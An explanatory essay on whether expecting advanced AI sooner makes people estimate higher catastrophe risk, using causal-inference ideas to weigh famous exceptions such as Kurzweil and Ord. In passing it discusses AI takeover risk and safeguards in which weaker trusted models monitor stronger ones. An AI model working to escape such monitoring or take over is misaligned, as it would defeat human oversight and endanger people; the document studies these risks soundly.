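# What well-known exceptions show about the link between AI timelines and catastrophe estimates

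## The claimed link between AI timelines and catastrophe estimates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually close to or beyond the human level. People who make such forecasts often also estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Many observers think the two estimates are linked, and that people fear advanced AI largely because they expect it within a few years rather than in a century. Those who disagree usually cite the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He reminded listeners of the radio programme Science Friday that he had predicted in 1999 that computers would match people by 2029, and he is still an optimist. They conclude that expecting AI soon can't be what makes people afraid of it.

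The view that Kurzweil is cited to refute has serious defenders. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that disagreement over the danger is "secretly still mostly about timelines". She recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) was more than a century away or perhaps only twenty years; now even many sceptics of the danger expect it within ten. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These respondents were at least willing to give distance as a reason for calm, but the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, and agreeing with it doesn't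 reveal which came first.

### The terms

A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and the estimate can differ by decades depending on which level is meant. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two events sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, and the survey team could not explain the gap. Field's survey instead defines AGI as AI that beats the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 attendees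 of a meeting on existential risk about AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

A *risk estimate*, informally called "p(doom)", is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, with the outcome and the period stated. These estimates vary enormously. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. The wording matters a lot here too. The safety leaders gave a probability for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and one of them put extinction alone below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment. The question also didn't mention AI, and another respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation, so that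 person's number is not strictly a risk estimate as defined here.

The *link* is the statistical association, across a population of people, between earlier timelines and higher risk estimates. The *causal account* is the further claim that people have higher risk estimates because they have earlier timelines. The link could easily exist without the causal account being true. AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom* raises one way this might happen. If gloomy answers cluster even across largely unrelated questions, a general pessimism may be driving all of them, including the answers about timelines.

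An *exception* is a person whose timeline and risk estimate go against the link. *Short-timeline optimists* expect advanced AI soon but give a low risk estimate. Kurzweil is the standard example. He told an MIT audience that the threats are real but that "we are not doomed to fail" (MIT SHASS, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, 2025). *Long-timeline pessimists* expect advanced AI late but give a high risk estimate. One is the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 gave smarter-than-human AI only even odds of arriving this century and still ranked it the largest existential risk.

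Whether a timeline is early or late, or a catastrophe estimate high or low, depends on the group it is compared with. In July 2026 Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI (systems capable of taking over the world) was 2038. That is five years later than the safety leaders' median date and nine years earlier than the 2023 researchers' task forecast, though each had a different level of AI in mind. Ord can therefore count as a long-timeline pessimist among the safety leaders and as an ordinary short-timeline forecaster among the researchers.

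### Three claims behind one slogan

"Timelines drive risk" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them without noticing.

The link can be a causal claim about beliefs, that changing when people expect advanced AI changes how risky they think it is. Testing this requires knowing how people's risk estimates move when something shifts their timelines. Supporters like to cite Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who left Google in May 2023 and warned that AI may soon grow smarter than people, as Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported. Hinton's timeline shortened and his alarm grew together, but another of his beliefs also changed. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain and had changed his mind, partly because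 many copies of one model can share at once whatever any of them learns. That change could have both shortened his timeline and raised his estimate of the danger, without either causing the other.

The slogan can also be a claim about the world, that catastrophe is likelier if advanced AI arrives earlier, whatever anyone believes. A commenter on *Against a General Factor of Doom* argues that the world would then have less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and judges that the later worlds are likelier to avoid an AI takeover. In those worlds, more money and researchers will have gone into preventing a takeover, and science and mathematics will have had another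 eight to eighteen years to produce something useful. Forethought also expects the later worlds to have a slower *takeoff*, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A slower takeoff helps because the most workable safeguards use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, which is harder when each generation is far more capable than the last.

One of Forethought's reasons for linking late AI to slow takeoff is that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI will both arrive late and develop slowly afterwards. Late arrival is then evidence of a slow takeoff rather than a cause of it. Delaying AI by ten years in a world where improvements come easily wouldn't necessarily slow the takeoff, although the extra decade of preparation would still be worth something. Some people also doubt that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. AI Impacts interprets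 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, as thinking that each makes the other less likely.

Forethought's own strongest counterargument is that today's methods may be unusually safe. Developers first train current systems on human writing, which teaches the systems a good deal about human values, and later AI may come from a different method without that advantage. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that a superintelligent AI could remove most other dangers, so delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to threats such as engineered pathogens. McAleese finds that delay still lowers the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with the rest. The claim that earlier AI is more dangerous seems more likely true than not, at least for takeover, but it is a separate open question, and either it or the causal account could be true without the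 other. Early arrival might be dangerous even if most people haven't thought about why, and a near date might frighten people even if the date makes little difference to the risk.

The third meaning is arithmetic. Most risk estimates carry a deadline, and AI that hasn't arrived by the deadline can't have caused a catastrophe before it. So:

risk by 2100 = (chance that AI arrives by 2100) × (risk by 2100, given that it arrives by then)

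In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, for example, Ord's 2020 estimate put the chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance of humanity remaining in charge of its future through that transition at 80%. The risk is therefore 20% if such a system arrives, and about 10% overall. The 50% was in line with surveys of AI experts and the public, and Ord based the 20% on how hard alignment researchers were finding their work.

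Two people can agree that AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe once it exists, yet give different estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of arriving by then gets 18%, while someone who gives it a 10% chance gets 2%. If everybody reasoned like this, a survey with a 2100 deadline would show a link between timelines and catastrophe estimates even though nobody disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Without the deadline, the gap would shrink, and people who are certain that AI will come eventually would all say 20%. This is why *Existential risk from AI survey results* includes a warning with its comparison of published figures that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and Ord's after a hundred years.

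The arithmetic matters when someone places a good share of their probability for AI's arrival after the deadline. It makes almost no difference when two people expect AI in 2030 and 2040 and both estimate the risk by 2100. All 59 safety leaders placed their even-odds date between 2027 and 2045, so a 2100 deadline can't account for much of the weak association among them (r = −0.25, with later dates going with lower risk).

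People also may not arrive at their estimates by multiplying. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers for the probability that AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at any time, and another group for the probability that this happens within a hundred years. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, and both medians were 5%. The formula would give a similarly small gap for people who mostly expect AI this century. But respondents were also asked to assume the AI would exist, and their mean probability for extremely bad outcomes was then only 9%. If AI of that level is what poses the danger, assuming it arrives should raise the estimate, or at least not lower it. The question's format may fully explain the lower figure, since respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Even so, it would be rash to assume that people calculate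 the risk estimates they give.

Arithmetic makes the causal account true in a thin sense. If someone sees a 20% chance of catastrophe if AI arrives, and raises their probability of arrival by 2100 from 50% to 90%, their overall estimate of catastrophe should rise from 10% to 18%. But people who say that short timelines frighten people also mean that a near date makes AI itself look more dangerous, so that the 20% rises too. This can be tested by asking for a *conditional forecast*, a probability that assumes some other event happens. Forecasters could be asked how likely catastrophe is if AI of this level arrives in 2030, and how likely it is if the arrival is in 2080.

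### What people do with a famous name

The dispute over well-known exceptions is mainly about the causal account, which concerns how a person's timeline relates to that person's fear of catastrophe. What Kurzweil or Ord believes is therefore direct evidence about it. Nobody's opinion affects the multiplication, and for the claim about the world, these opinions are only expert testimony, which deserves as much weight as the speaker's knowledge and arguments earn. Kurzweil's calm about 2029 doesn't make 2029 a safe date.

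Even when the question is whether short timelines cause high catastrophe estimates, people draw two opposite conclusions from a single case, and both are faulty. Some conclude that timelines don't drive fear because one man expects AI almost at once and isn't afraid. His case would refute the causal account only if the account held that an early date always produces a high estimate, whatever else a person believes, and hardly anyone who has thought about it would say that.

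The opposite mistake is to count the exception in the account's favour. Sometimes people do this by citing the proverb that the exception proves the rule. More often, they suspect that he has a motive for being calm. Kurzweil could easily have one, since he is chief AI officer of a robotics firm he co-founded and has worked for Google. The suspicion may be right. But if frightened people with early dates support the account, and calm people with early dates also support it because something must be clouding their judgement, then no one with an early date could count against it.

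Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI very soon but are calm about it also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world, so their timelines are long in the sense that matters. If their calm were the only evidence of that long timeline, her view would be unfalsifiable. But she offers an independent check, a question that anyone can ask an optimist before asking about risk. If in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make in each calendar year? In October 2025 Cotra told Wiblin that people's views on AI risk correlate closely with how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. An optimist who expected centuries of progress within months and still gave a low risk estimate would be evidence against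 her view.

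## What a single exception can and cannot refute

How much such an optimist would weaken the causal account depends on how strong a version of it is at issue. The four versions below all concern AGI and a person's probability that AI ever causes human extinction. That probability has no deadline, so an earlier arrival date doesn't raise it merely by leaving more time for extinction to happen.

- A universal rule: everyone who expects AGI by 2030 gives a higher risk estimate than anyone who expects it in 2070 or later.
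- A sufficient or necessary condition: expecting AGI by 2030 is enough to push anyone's risk estimate above 10%, or nobody goes above 10% without expecting AGI by 2030.
- An average effect: moving everyone's AGI date forward by forty years would raise risk estimates on average.
- A share of the disagreement: differences in AGI dates account for most of the differences in risk estimates.

A single genuine exception refutes the rule that people who expect AGI sooner always give higher estimates of catastrophe. The rule is false if one person who expects AGI in 2030 gives a lower estimate than one person who expects it in 2080.

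A calm person who expects AGI by 2030 refutes the claim that an early date is sufficient for fear. That claim is the more tempting one, because it is easy to think that anyone who truly believed in such a date would be terrified. Refuting the claim that an early date is necessary for fear takes a frightened person with a late date. Kurzweil's example therefore does not refute the second claim, and Ord's position in 2020 does not refute the first.

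The political scientist Levy, in *Case Studies*, agrees that a single case can falsify a claim of necessity or sufficiency, provided that measurement error is low. By "falsify" he means greatly reduce confidence in the claim, not strictly disprove it. His example is that one clear war between two democracies would badly damage the claim that democracies never go to war with each other. He adds that a small number of cases can do the same to a claim that one thing is "nearly always" followed by another. Kurzweil alone therefore cannot falsify a claim that has been weakened from "always" to "nearly always", but he and a dozen others like him could.

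A single exception does not refute a claim about an average effect. Smoking shortens lives on average even though some lifelong smokers live to ninety-five, because the average includes people whom smoking harmed little or not at all. In the same way, short AI timelines could raise the average risk estimate among thousands of people while leaving some people's estimates unchanged.

A single exception also can't refute a claim about how much of the disagreement over the danger timelines account for, but data on many people could. This is the version closest to Cotra's remark that the disagreement is "mostly about timelines". Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For the safety leaders' correlation of −0.25, that share is about 6%, far less than half. But their dates were all fairly close together,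 and Cotra was also talking about sceptics outside that group, so the figure doesn't settle whether she is right.

### Causes that work only in combination

Most ordinary causal claims have exceptions, so a defender of the causal account can admit exceptions without retreating. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie describes investigators who conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short-circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. They also know it wasn't sufficient, since there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, and a sprinkler in the right spot would have stopped it. They mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together enough to start the fire, and that no other such set was present that day.

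Mackie calls a cause of this kind an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. He thinks many general causal claims have the same structure. For example, eating sweets causes tooth decay, although some people have unusually resistant teeth and others get decay without eating sweets.

An early AGI date could work like this. Suppose someone believes that researchers will need about thirty years to learn how to control AGI. If AGI is coming in 2030 they will not be ready, and if it is coming in 2070 they probably will be. Neither the early date nor the belief about control is frightening by itself, but the two are frightening together. Someone else may think that nobody will ever be able to control AGI, and will be afraid whatever the date. In Mackie's form:

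high risk estimate = (early date *and* a belief that control will take decades) *or* (a belief that control is impossible) *or* ...

In a world like this, expecting AI early does cause fear. That is consistent with there being short-timeline optimists, who expect AI early but don't hold the belief about control, and long-timeline pessimists, who are afraid for a different reason.

Mackie also points out that a causal question always assumes some range of cases for comparison, which he calls the causal field. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer, we may mean why he has it now and didn't before, and the answer may be exposure to radiation. But we may also mean why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Radiation can't explain that difference, because all the men were exposed to it.

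The claim that timelines explain most of the disagreement over risk is incomplete unless it specifies which people are disagreeing. Among people who all expect AGI within a few years, timelines can't explain much of the disagreement, however strongly they affect each person's risk estimate. Timelines could have explained far more of it a decade ago, when, as Cotra recalls, people's forecasts were much further apart. Similarly, timelines could explain little of the disagreement inside an AI company and much of it among the general public.

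### The risk estimate nobody observes

Kurzweil's calm doesn't even settle whether his own early date has made him more afraid. To find out, one would need two numbers: his risk estimate with the date he holds, and the estimate he would give if he expected AGI decades later. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the reasoning, building on work by Donald Rubin. Each person has one potential outcome under each of two causes, and the effect on that person is the difference:

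effect on a person = (estimate if they believed 2030) − (estimate if they believed 2070)

We can see a person's risk estimate under the timeline they hold, but not the estimate they would give under another. This is an example of what Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Similarly, if a child spends a year in a new arithmetic programme, we can see their test score afterwards, but never the score they would have got after a year in the old programme.

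One way around the problem is to assume that the person otherwise stays the same over time. This assumption usually works for a light switch being flicked up and down, but it is much riskier for people. Hinton changed his mind about more than his timeline, so his earlier views are a poor guide to what he would think today if he expected advanced AI to arrive later.

Another difficulty is that nobody can assign Kurzweil a date of 2070 the way a school can assign a child to either programme. People can only give him reasons to believe it. If he learned that electricity shortages would hold up computing for forty years, he might move his date without changing his other opinions. If he became convinced that human intelligence is far harder to reproduce than he had thought, he would probably also revise his view of what the machines will be able to do. His risk estimate might well differ between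 the two cases, so "the estimate he would give if he expected 2070" is a little vague until someone specifies what changed his mind.

The other way around the problem is to estimate an average across people instead of an effect for one individual. An example with five invented people shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The table lists both potential estimates for each person, which no real survey could do, and the date each person actually holds.

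| Person | Estimate if they believed 2030 | Estimate if they believed 2070 | Effect of the earlier date | Date they hold | Estimate we see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | +20 points | 2070 | 20% |
| B | 30% | 15% | +15 points | 2070 | 15% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2030 | 1% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 0 | 2070 | 90% |
| E | 5% | 8% | −3 points | 2030 | 5% |
| Mean | 33.2% | 26.8% | +6.4 points | | |

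The earlier date raises A's and B's estimates, leaves C's and D's unchanged, and slightly lowers E's, since E might think that today's methods of building AI are safer than later ones. The average effect is (20 + 15 + 0 + 0 − 3) ÷ 5 = +6.4 points, so the causal account is true of this group on average.

A survey would suggest the opposite. The two people who expect AGI in 2030, C and E, have a mean estimate of 3%, while the three who expect it in 2070 have a mean of about 42%. Anyone who interpreted this difference as causal would conclude that expecting AGI soon lowers a person's risk estimate by about 39 percentage points.

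Holland calls a difference of this kind the prima facie effect. The earlier date has lowered the estimates of C and E by 1.5 points on average. The other 37 points arise because C and E would give far lower estimates than the rest even if all five expected AGI in 2070. The error can also go the other way. If A and D held the 2030 date and the others held 2070, the means would be 65% and 8%, a gap of 57 points, which is about nine times the true average effect.

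Random assignment solves the problem in principle. There are ten ways to choose two of the five people to hold the 2030 date, and the resulting gaps average exactly +6.4 points. But with so few people, a single draw could produce a gap anywhere from −39 to +57 points, so a real experiment would need many more people.

C and E, the group's short-timeline optimists, give similar dates and estimates, but the early date had no effect on one's estimate and slightly lowered the other's. A sixth person might estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe if their date were 2030 and only 1% if it were 2070. With a date of 2030, that person would give the same answers as E, even though the early date had made their estimate five times as high. A low estimate from someone with an early date is therefore weak evidence about how the date affected that estimate.

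For the same reason, a famous exception can't directly refute even the claim that an early date raises *everybody's* estimate. Someone who starts with a very low estimate can raise it and still have one of the lowest. A single exception can refute the universal rule in the list above only because that rule is about the dates and estimates people actually hold, which we can observe.

The same invented people also show that believing in an earlier date can raise risk estimates on average and still explain almost none of the disagreement about risk. Imagine a large population with equal numbers of people like A, B, C, D and E, in which half of each type believe 2030 and half believe 2070. A survey would now find the correct average effect of +6.4 points. But dates would account for only about 1% of the variation in risk estimates, because nearly all of it comes from differences between the types.

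### From groups to individuals and back

Nobody in the table has an effect of +6.4 points. The table's numbers are invented, but real data can show the same pattern. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) found that some claims in experimental psychology, based on typical group-level analyses, described only a minority of the participants, sometimes a tiny one. They also simulated sets of group-level effects that matched the responses of no single participant. Holland warns that if effects differ a lot from person to person, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to a particular person. A solid finding that early dates raise risk estimates by six points on average therefore wouldn't justify attributing six points of Hinton's estimate to his timeline.

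The best-known demonstration that correlations across groups can differ from correlations across individuals is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Robinson used data from the 1930 United States census, in which about 10% of foreign-born residents aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the country. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. But the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across the census's nine large regions. Places with a higher percentage of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants were more likely to be illiterate. This can happen if immigrants settle mainly where the native-born population is unusually literate.

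To avoid the mistake, one would need to know how many of the immigrants can't read. Regional percentages give only the share of immigrants in each region and the share of people who can't read, and many different answers fit the same percentages. Inferring individual behaviour from group figures is now called the ecological fallacy, though Robinson didn't use that name.

People can make the same mistake when arguing about AI timelines. Suppose a survey found that professions that expected AGI sooner, on average, also gave higher average risk estimates. It wouldn't follow that the people within each profession who expect AGI soonest are the most worried. Software engineers might, on average, expect AGI sooner than economists and fear it more, even if the engineers who expect it soonest are enthusiastic about it.

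Robinson compared people with groups of people. The causal account also requires comparing different people at one time with the same person at different times. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, illustrate the difference with Ellen Hamaker's typing example. Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes, because experienced typists are both quicker and more accurate, but each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

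People who are enthusiastic about technology could easily expect AGI earlier than others and also fear it less, so that early dates went with low risk estimates across the population. Each of them might still grow more worried whenever their own date moved closer. If so, even a large number of people like Kurzweil, who combine an early date with low concern, would not refute the claim that shorter timelines make a person more worried.

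Fisher and colleagues then measured how much the two kinds of correlation differ in practice, using six existing datasets in which the same people gave many measurements over time. In one dataset, 78 people, some with anxiety or depression and some healthy, rated their feelings four times a day for thirty days. Comparing different people at one moment gave an average correlation of 0.71 between depressed mood and worry. Following each person through the month gave an average of only 0.40, and individual results ranged from −0.11 to 0.89, with almost no link between low mood and worry for some participants.

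Across the six datasets, correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between group snapshots. Some of this difference is expected because each snapshot contained largely the same people on a different occasion, whereas each individual correlation came from a different person. The researchers also judged that the average individual and group correlations agreed in four of nine comparisons. These are correlations in mood and heart rate rather than effects of beliefs, so they can't show how much people differ in their reactions to AI timelines, but they do make it unwise to assume that everyone reacts alike.

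The reverse inference is also a fallacy. Proof that Kurzweil's early date had no effect on his fear would establish only what is in C's row of the table. The population could still include A, B and many more people like them.

### Why an exception doesn't confirm the account

Coming across a person by chance who expects advanced AI soon but is calm about it is evidence against the claim that early timelines make people more afraid, though usually very weak evidence. If the claim is true and nothing masks the effect, such people should be scarcer than they would otherwise be.

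Mackie's analysis makes it easy to explain such evidence away. He deliberately allows people to assert a causal claim without being able to name the other conditions involved. That is reasonable, since people knew that sweets rot teeth long before they could list everything else that matters. But it also lets a defender of the claim say that some further condition must have been missing when someone with an early date is calm, and that some other cause must have been at work when someone with a late date is afraid. As long as nobody has to specify the condition or the other cause, nobody's views could conflict with the claim.

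Some explanations of an exception are legitimate and not just excuses. Levy notes that a case may only seem to contradict a theory because the researcher measured something wrongly, overlooked an important part of the context, or applied the theory to a kind of case it never covered. Kurzweil's critics can make similar points, for example that the computers he expects to match people in 2029 are less powerful than the AI other people fear.

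Levy also warns that researchers can use such inquiries, without realising it, to dismiss evidence against a theory they like. The research on war between democracies shows how hard this is to rule out. Most investigations of the disputed cases have concluded that one of the countries wasn't a democracy or that the conflict wasn't a war. They may all be correct, but it matters whether the researchers looked as hard at the cases that suited the theory. Someone who asks whether Kurzweil really expects AGI soon should ask the same about the frightened people they cite as evidence for the link.

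As Levy says, a repaired theory should be tested against new evidence. A defender might decide that early dates frighten only people who expect a fast takeoff. To test this, they can ask a new group of people with early dates about takeoff, and then about risk. If the calm ones expect a fast takeoff just as often as the frightened ones do, the repair has failed. If they expect it much less often, the causal account has gained some support, which comes from the group's answers and not from Kurzweil's calm, which only prompted the idea. The repair also narrows the claim from "timelines drive fear" to "timelines drive fear among people who expect a fast takeoff", and the narrower claim should not get credit for the broader one.

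### When one case carries weight

Single examples are still useful because they show that a combination of views is possible. One real case is enough to correct someone who has never met a short-timeline optimist and assumes that nobody could expect AGI by 2030, understand what that means and remain calm. Levy compares the use of one real case to show that an idea applies somewhere with an "existence proof" in mathematics, which needs only one instance.

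The example shows only that somebody holds both views, and people can hold views that contradict each other. Showing that the views are consistent also requires setting out the person's reasons. For example, someone can consistently think that AGI will arrive in 2030 and that its developers will notice and correct dangerous behaviour in time. They may be badly wrong, but they can be calm about the risk and still believe their own dates.

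The political scientist Harry Eckstein gave a stronger defence of single cases in 1975, arguing that some are much harder tests of a theory than others. Levy explains that a *least-likely case* is one in which, given everything else we know, the theory should fail. If it succeeds there, it will probably succeed in easier cases too. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the singer's line about making it in New York. A *most-likely case* is one in which the theory should succeed, so a failure there is very damaging. We learn little when a theory fails in a least-likely case or succeeds in a most-likely one.

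Levy's example is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. One theory of foreign policy treats a government as a single rational actor, and it should have fit a small group of leaders facing nuclear war perfectly. Rival theories, which stress bureaucratic routine and bargaining between officials, should have fit badly. But Allison's evidence appeared to contradict many of the rational-actor predictions and to match those of the rival theories. Evidence of bureaucratic routine in an ordinary budget would not have been surprising.

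By this standard Kurzweil is a poor test of the causal account. He has been an optimist about technology for decades and has made his career in it, so an early date should frighten him less than almost anyone, and his calm is only weak evidence against the account. A much harder test would be someone who expects AGI by 2030, expects a fast takeoff, thinks that controlling AGI will take decades of research and has no money in the industry. If that person gave a risk estimate of 1%, defenders of the account would need to explain why. A lifelong optimist whose risk estimate jumped when they began to expect AGI sooner, while their other opinions stayed the same, would be strong evidence for the account.

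Levy says such tests require that the theory make fairly precise predictions, that measurement error be low, and that the researcher specify beforehand which evidence would count for or against the theory. Famous exceptions usually fail the last condition. People cite Kurzweil because they already know he is calm, so his case can't be a surprising test for them.

*Paired Comparison and Theory Development* summarises Arend Lijphart's view that one case doesn't necessarily justify accepting or rejecting a theory. Critics also object to choosing cases by their outcome, known as "selecting on the dependent variable". Levy accepts that this is a serious problem when every case has the same outcome, because researchers will then underestimate the strength of a cause. For instance, a list of ten AI experts who are calm about catastrophe can't show whether short timelines make people more worried,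 because it leaves out everyone whom short timelines frightened.

But Levy thinks the right way to choose people depends on the claim being tested. To test whether an early date is sufficient for fear, one should collect people with early dates, without looking at their risk estimates first. To test whether it is necessary, one should collect frightened people and look up their dates, which the critics' general rule forbids. Neither method can measure an average effect, which requires people with different dates and a reason to think they are otherwise comparable.

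We can also learn from one person by reconstructing step by step how their opinion changed. Political scientists call this process tracing, and Levy considers it especially useful for studying the perceptions and choices of individual leaders. The case doesn't have to be a hard test, and Rohlfing reports that Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen think most-likely and least-likely cases make no sense in this kind of work. Hinton may be a better subject for it than Kurzweil, because Hinton's views changed. If dated interviews showed that his alarm rose after his timeline shortened but before he changed his mind about how computer models compare with brains, he would be a much better example for the causal account.

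## Checking that a well-known case is really an exception

Before a famous person can count for or against the causal account, we need to know what that person thinks about both the date and the danger. This is often hard to establish, because the date usually comes from one interview and the attitude to danger from another, perhaps years apart, and somebody else has put the two together. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of well-known people's figures, comes with a warning against comparing the figures directly, because they differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom".

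Six questions catch most of the problems.

1. Which level of AI does the date refer to? Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version of it. Their date may be early only because their standard is low.
2. Is the date a median or an earliest guess? Someone who says that AGI "could" arrive by 2030 may see a 10% chance of that and put the even-odds date at 2050. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difference with a die that has a star on one face for certain and may have one on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer to how confident you should be that a star *will* come up, and four in six to whether one *could*.
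3. What counts as catastrophe? In the 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a group of sceptical forecasters gave a median of 0.12% for AI causing human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100. For a wider set of disasters, which included AI halving the population or making most people miserable, their median was 7.6%.
4. Over what period? The same sceptics gave 30% for the wider set of disasters over the next thousand years.
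5. Does the estimate assume that the AI arrives? Ord's figure in 2020 was 10% overall and 20% if AI more intelligent than humanity arrives, and people could quote either as his view.
6. Do the date and the risk estimate come from the same time? One worried participant in the 2023 study went from 60% to 30% within two months, partly because the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

If one of the answers is missing, the person may still be an exception, but nobody has shown it yet.

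### Kurzweil, Ord and two company leaders

Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI passes this check easily. On Science Friday he described AGI as a computer that can do basically anything a human can, which is a demanding standard. He has given the same year since 1999, so there is no risk of pairing an outdated timeline with a newer view of catastrophe. In an interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028 that AGI had arrived. This suggests that 2029 is closer to his latest date than to his earliest, and that his median is slightly before 2029.

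Kurzweil is very probably a short-timeline optimist, but the evidence for his optimism is his tone rather than a risk estimate. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he counted AI among the technologies that are "potentially existential risks" but took comfort from history. David Honigmann, reviewing one of Kurzweil's books in the *Spectator*, reports that it lists AI running rogue among the threats to humanity, and that Kurzweil is "cautiously optimistic" about them all. These remarks include no probability or deadline. A cautious optimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 15%. The median researcher in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave 5%, so at 15% Kurzweil would be more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher and would not be an exception. It hardly matters whether his estimate assumes that AGI arrives, because he is nearly certain that it will.

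Ord did give numbers, but they support different verdicts. The even odds he gave in 2020 put his median around 2100, much later than the researchers' 2047 for machines doing every task. His overall risk of 10% was above the researchers' median of 5% for the next hundred years but below their mean of 14.4%, so it is doubtful that he was a pessimist on that comparison. Assuming the AI arrives, his estimate was 20%, more than twice the researchers' average of 9% for extremely bad outcomes under a similar assumption. The second comparison is better here because a late date lowers the overall figure. On that basis, Ord in 2020 was a real long-timeline pessimist, though a milder one than people expect when they hear that he ranked AI as the largest existential risk.

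By July 2026 Ord's median was 2038, but his 10% risk estimate dates from 2020. He may never have held both views at once, so it would be a mistake to present him as someone who expects AI fairly soon and sees a 10% risk. His timeline estimates from 2020 and 2026 also refer to different levels of AI, so the difference between them isn't a clean measure of how far he changed his mind.

Building AI isn't a risk estimate, so the heads of AI companies can't be counted as short-timeline optimists just because they talk about powerful AI arriving soon and keep building it. Their public remarks often leave most of the six questions unanswered. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A person could cite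 these remarks as confidence or as alarm. They give no date for any further level of AI and no probability of any outcome, so they can't establish whether Altman is an exception.

Elon Musk, who also runs an AI developer, shows why it is worth looking for a person's actual risk estimate. He is enthusiastic about AI and thinks it should go ahead, but Windows Central reports that he put the chance of AI ending humanity at 20%. According to Kurzweil, Musk expected AGI in 2026. An early date and a 20% risk fit the link between short timelines and high catastrophe estimates, so it would be a mistake to classify Musk as a short-timeline optimist because of his enthusiasm. This classification is still provisional, because the date comes from Kurzweil's summary of Musk's view, the risk figure comes from a news report, and the two may be a couple of years apart.

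### Cotra's second date

On the first of the six questions, Cotra argues that many people who expect AGI early but remain calm expect AI to transform the physical world much later. If that is right, they look like exceptions only because people asked them about the wrong milestone.

Cotra's post for Planned Obsolescence, which appeared by February 2026, describes three views of what would happen once AI could do all the intellectual work of science and engineering.

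On the fast view, AI takes over AI research and improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses people within months. Batteries, materials and spacecraft barely change in that time. Then, within weeks or months, the new AI develops technology that would have taken people centuries.

On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but it first has to automate the physical work of making chips, machines and power supplies. Progress is more gradual, and people would see signs of it in the world before science was fully automated. It still takes only years to get from automated science to an unrecognisable world.

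Cotra suspects that most sceptics hold neither view and instead expect automated research to speed up progress modestly, or merely to keep it going when it would otherwise have stalled.

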